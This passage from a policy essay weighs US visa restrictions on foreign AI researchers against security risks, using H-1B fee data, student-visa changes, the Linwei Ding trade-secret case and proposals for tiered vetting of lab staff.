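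Trump renewed the proclamation in September 2026 for another year, but the court order still blocked the fee, according to Brown Immigration Law, a firm that tracks the case. Anderson (2026) notes in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the renewal came with further restrictions on hiring. Under one of them, agencies must scrutinise H-1B employers that have laid off American workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*.

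Trump cites a 92 percent fall in H-1B registrations by outsourcing firms as evidence that the fee works, according to WBAP's *H-1B Outsourcing Registrations Take A 92% Hit* (2026). The fee may well have caused much of the fall, since these firms bring many of their workers from abroad. But the new lottery weighting began in the same year and also makes it harder to win visas for lower-paid staff. Fewer registrations from outsourcing firms should leave more places for everyone else, including AI companies, so a restriction on the H-1B can help some of the people Scharre wants to attract.

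In August 2026, the administration proposed a different fee that would be much worse for them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265, on top of any other fee, for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for holders of American advanced degrees.

| New H-1B worker | 2025 proclamation (blocked) | August 2026 proposal |
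|---|---|---|
| Company hires someone from abroad | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Company hires a foreign graduate already in the United States | Nothing | $103,265 |
| University hires someone from abroad | $100,000 | Nothing |

The proposed fee would thus apply to the graduates the proclamation exempted. It would also give researchers another reason to stay in academic jobs.

Spread over the usual six years of an H-1B, the $103,265 fee comes to about $17,200 a year. That is 22 percent of salary for a worker earning $80,000 but only 4 percent for a researcher earning $400,000, so the fee would crudely select for higher-paid workers. The largest AI companies could easily afford it. A startup would have to pay upfront, with no guarantee that the new employee would stay. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the government would collect about $8.8 billion a year.

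### Students

Changes to student visas could do more damage than the H-1B fees, because most foreign researchers enter the country as students. In early April 2025 the government revoked the visas of about 1,800 students and exchange visitors at 280 colleges, often without explanation. On 25 April, according to Brookings, the administration announced it would restore their status. It has since revoked more visas, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, puts the total at more than 6,000. The revocations affect a small share of foreign students but may worry many who keep their visas.

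US policy towards Chinese students has swung back and forth. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students who had ties to the Communist Party or were studying in critical fields. By August Trump was saying that the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students.

The administration has also proposed limiting student stays to four years. At present, most students can stay for as long as their degree takes. Lawfare points out that the limit would cover doctoral students, whose programmes normally last longer. They would presumably have to apply for more time partway through their research, with no certainty of getting it. NRI Pulse, an Indian-American newspaper, says the department's reasons are visa abuse and concern that foreign students may be crowding out Americans. The newspaper describes the limit as still under consideration.

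Ending OPT would affect far more people. Scharre and his co-authors warned in 2019 that ending or limiting the programme "would be a mistake", and called it the country's largest source of temporary high-skilled immigrants. In 2016, 172,000 foreign STEM graduates received work permits through OPT, up from 73,000 two years earlier. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration has said it intends to end the programme.

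OPT matters because it gives graduates several attempts at the H-1B lottery. With a 30 percent chance each year, a graduate who enters three times has about a 66 percent chance of getting a visa. Without OPT, most graduates would get at most one attempt, and only if they found a sponsor before finishing their degree.

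## Do the gains from Chinese researchers outweigh the security risks?

Scharre thinks they do. He says the United States "nets out in a massive way" from the flow of talent. In the 2023 interview, the host from the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Chinese scientists might learn in the United States and pass their knowledge to China, even if they never move back. Scharre agreed that this is a problem. He said China uses more than 200 talent recruitment plans, the best known being the Thousand Talents Program, to tap the knowledge of Chinese scientists abroad. He wants more screening of people before they arrive and more investigation of academic espionage.

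The FBI warns that Chinese recruitment programmes encourage people to steal technology, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. Joining one is not espionage in itself, though, and many recruits just take a job in China. China also has ways to get American secrets that turning researchers away would not affect. *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* (Burke, 2021) lists hacking from inside China and joint ventures that coerce American firms into handing over technology.

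### When one theft could outweigh many researchers

Scharre supported his answer with figures on how many researchers come and how many stay, but those figures don't measure how much secret information a researcher could take. Even if nearly nine in ten stay, one who copies a lab's most valuable files could harm the country more than many of the others help it. Those files are probably model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to develop it. An insider could also take training methods, some of which a person can remember without copying any files.

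A rough calculation shows how costly thefts would have to be before keeping Chinese researchers out made sense. Suppose a researcher's work is worth *v* a year to the United States, and that China would gain *w* if the same person worked there instead. Each year there is a probability *p* that this person steals something important, at a cost of *L*. China would get some of these secrets anyway, through hacking or another insider, so let *r* be the share of losses that exclusion would really prevent. Exclusion pays only if

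*p* × *r* × *L* > *v* + *w*

If one Chinese researcher in 1,000 commits a serious theft each year and exclusion would prevent half of the losses, exclusion benefits the United States only when the average theft does more harm than losing 2,000 years of one researcher's work. If China would gain as much from each excluded researcher as the United States loses, the threshold rises to 4,000 years.

Nobody knows *p*, because undetected thefts aren't counted. The cost *L* also varies greatly by job. A doctoral student who publishes everything has access to little worth stealing, while an engineer who can copy an unreleased model could take something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, based on CNAS's January 2025 estimate of what frontier development requires. The objection to Scharre is therefore strong for a few people inside the leading labs and weak for most student visa applicants.

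### The Google engineer

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23, earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two American chip design firms before joining Google in 2019. In 2020, in the final stages of getting a green card, he began talking to a recruiter in China.

Ding started moving Google's documents out in May 2022, the month he first spoke to a Beijing startup that wanted a chief technology officer. He copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the secrets covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software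 that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but doesn't mention model weights.

Ding meanwhile founded a company in China and told investors he could copy and adapt Google's system. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure at an international level.

Google was slow to notice. Copying files through Notes removed the identifying details that Google's monitoring software looked for. An intern swiped Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, and nobody compared the badge records with the location of his laptop. In early December 2023 an investigator asked him about some uploads, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. Google discovered the rest only after an outsider told it about his pitch to investors in Beijing. When the FBI searched his house in January 2024, he had a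 one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. In the ruling, the judge called his thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the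 thefts (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The case partly supports the objection, because a mid-level engineer took an enormous amount of material from one of the world's richest technology companies and could probably have kept it if he had been more discreet. But it is poor evidence that China gained much. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that someone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

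The Ding case also raises problems for Scharre's remedies. Screening at the border would not have stopped Ding, who arrived more than a decade before his first theft and had no known contact with a recruiter until years after his arrival. Investigation worked, but only after a tip. A ban on foreign nationals might have missed him too, because US export rules treat green card holders like citizens, and Ding had probably received his card by the time he began copying files. Better controls on uploads, or checking badges against laptops, would have had a much better chance of stopping him.

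Even perfect controls on documents would not keep knowledge from leaving with employees. When Ding's Chinese business partner asked him about confidentiality, Ding replied that once a person had left the job, it applied to Google's documents but not to knowledge. He was wrong if he meant that former employees can legally reveal trade secrets from memory. But no lab can stop engineers from taking their general expertise to a new employer.

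### What broad suspicion costs

In messages from the trial, one of Ding's employees compared their situation to the hardships of Qian Xuesen, and Ding asked to drop the subject. Qian was an American-trained aerospace engineer who came under suspicion during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and lost his security clearance. He left for China, where he helped develop the country's first satellite and its intercontinental ballistic missiles.

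Qian is an extreme example, and China would presumably have built missiles without him eventually. But his case shows that if a single insider can do more damage than many ordinary researchers can make up for, driving out a single brilliant researcher can be just as harmful. In the formula, Qian is a case where *w* was very large.

Under the China Initiative, a programme from the first Trump administration, the Justice Department charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Some academics now fear a repeat because the Pentagon plans to use AI to check the Chinese connections of professors it funds. If the software confuses the dates or nature of a research partnership,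 it could make an innocent collaboration look like a secret one.

Evidence on how many people such policies drove away is weaker than the policies' critics suggest. Brookings counted more than 1,400 scientists who returned to China in 2021, which fits the critics' argument, but the pandemic and better jobs in China could also explain many of those departures. Some of the decline in the share of Chinese graduates who stay also began before the China Initiative, which started in late 2018. Burke reports that 90 percent of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates from 2006 to 2008 were still in the United States ten years later, compared with 83 percent of 2011 to 2013 graduates after only five years. Most of those five years came before the Initiative.

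In May 2020 President Trump also suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers who had ever worked or studied at an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The rule applied even to those who had done no military work. Burke argues that a broad reading of the rule would exempt few if any major Chinese universities, so it could exclude the graduates Scharre most wants to attract.

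By autumn 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the order. That is about 0.3 percent of the 363,000 Chinese people studying in the United States in 2018, so the direct effect was small. Burke expected a larger indirect effect because students unsure whether the order covered them would not apply and universities would hesitate to admit them. That is plausible, but he was writing less than a year after the order and could not measure it.

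### Nationality, vetting or security for everyone

The simplest way to protect frontier models from foreign insiders is to bar foreign nationals from using them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

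Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 proposal, describes this episode and reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Companies objected, and that June's executive order did not include the idea. CSET estimated that in 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, but a permanent bar would still remove a large part of the workforce at the most important labs.

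The proposal would instead vet people individually, with checks that depend on what they can reach.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government restricted lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities | Review of foreign travel, contacts and financial ties |
| Copy model weights or disable safeguards | Stricter checks modelled on security clearances, with continuous vetting |

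This is much better targeted than a ban, and it borrows from systems that defence and chip companies have used for decades. But as described, it might well have missed Ding. He worked on chips and data centres, so he would have needed only the most basic checks unless a lab extended the stricter ones to infrastructure.

Individual vetting can also turn back into discrimination by nationality. The warning signs include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. Almost any Chinese researcher who visits their parents would show both. Vetters would have to distinguish family ties from signs of recruitment, and the China Initiative is a reason to doubt they would always do it well.

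Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must also disclose the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report, which could reveal what counterintelligence officials know. Under the proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the employer only a recommendation on whether to grant access. This would protect sources, but a researcher who lost access might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake.

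Chinese nationals would still face special rules. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to their country. Labs can share some of it with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but China has no comparable exception. Burke found that waits for these licences had grown from a few weeks to six to eight months, long enough for a researcher to miss much of a project. The policy for military technical data is to refuse Chinese nationals outright, so labs would probably have to keep them away from some weapons-related tests.

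The remaining option is to make labs harder to steal from, whoever the thief is. The advice Scharre co-signed in 2025 best fits this option. The January CNAS paper recommends that the government and companies develop stronger security protocols for frontier AI infrastructure, with help from the National Security Agency and other bodies. It argues that restrictions on chip exports give China a particular motive to steal finished models. The March submission by Chilukuri and colleagues calls for both foreign talent and higher security requirements at labs and data centres.

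These recommendations work well together because the harder it is for any one employee to copy the weights, the less it matters whether a lab has misjudged someone's loyalty. Strong security also protects against hackers in China and against American employees who need money. Its main drawback is that researchers work more slowly when they need permission to open files or run experiments. Still, labs should probably start with security for everyone and reserve intrusive vetting for the few people who could do the most damage. Beijing can pressure researchers whose families live in China, so some extra scrutiny of such people in the most sensitive jobs is reasonable.

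### If AI does more of the research

Scharre made his argument when people did nearly all AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

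Any conclusion about immigration drawn from these trends is an inference and shouldn't be attributed to Scharre. His December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is relevant but doesn't settle the question. He said it would be "kind of bonkers" to dismiss the idea that human-level AI could transform society within decades. But he was wary of stories in which such an AI improves itself and "magic happens", because physical limits would remain.

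Automation might at first make each researcher more valuable. If AI does a share *s* of the work and people must do the rest, the same staff can complete 1 / (1 − *s*) times as much. Automating a quarter of the work would raise output to about 1.3 times its original level, and automating 90 percent would raise it to ten times. But once AI can do the remaining tasks, another researcher adds little, and progress depends mainly on how many chips a lab has. Recruiting the world's best people would then be a much smaller advantage than it was in 2023.

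A theft would also become more damaging, because a copy of a model that can do AI research is effectively a copy of a research staff, and the thief can run as many instances as their chips allow. In the earlier formula, if *v* and *w* halve and *L* doubles, exclusion becomes worthwhile at a quarter of the previous risk of theft. China's shortage of advanced chips would limit how much it could do with a stolen model, which makes export controls more useful.

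Scharre has given a reason to think a theft would do less damage. He told 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs means little for military power, because the US military is at least five years behind in adopting AI. A theft that closed that gap would therefore change little militarily. This is less reassuring if automated research makes a year's lead in capability much larger than it used to be, or if the stolen model is useful for cyberattacks, where Scharre expects AI to take effect much faster.

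The balance of gains and risks also changes if labs become more secretive. Scharre gives algorithms little weight in his framework because they spread quickly, but he acknowledged in the same interview that leading labs might "go dark" and stop publishing. Their methods would then stay secret for longer, and the people who know them would be more valuable to China. Forcing those people out of American labs could give China the methods without any theft.
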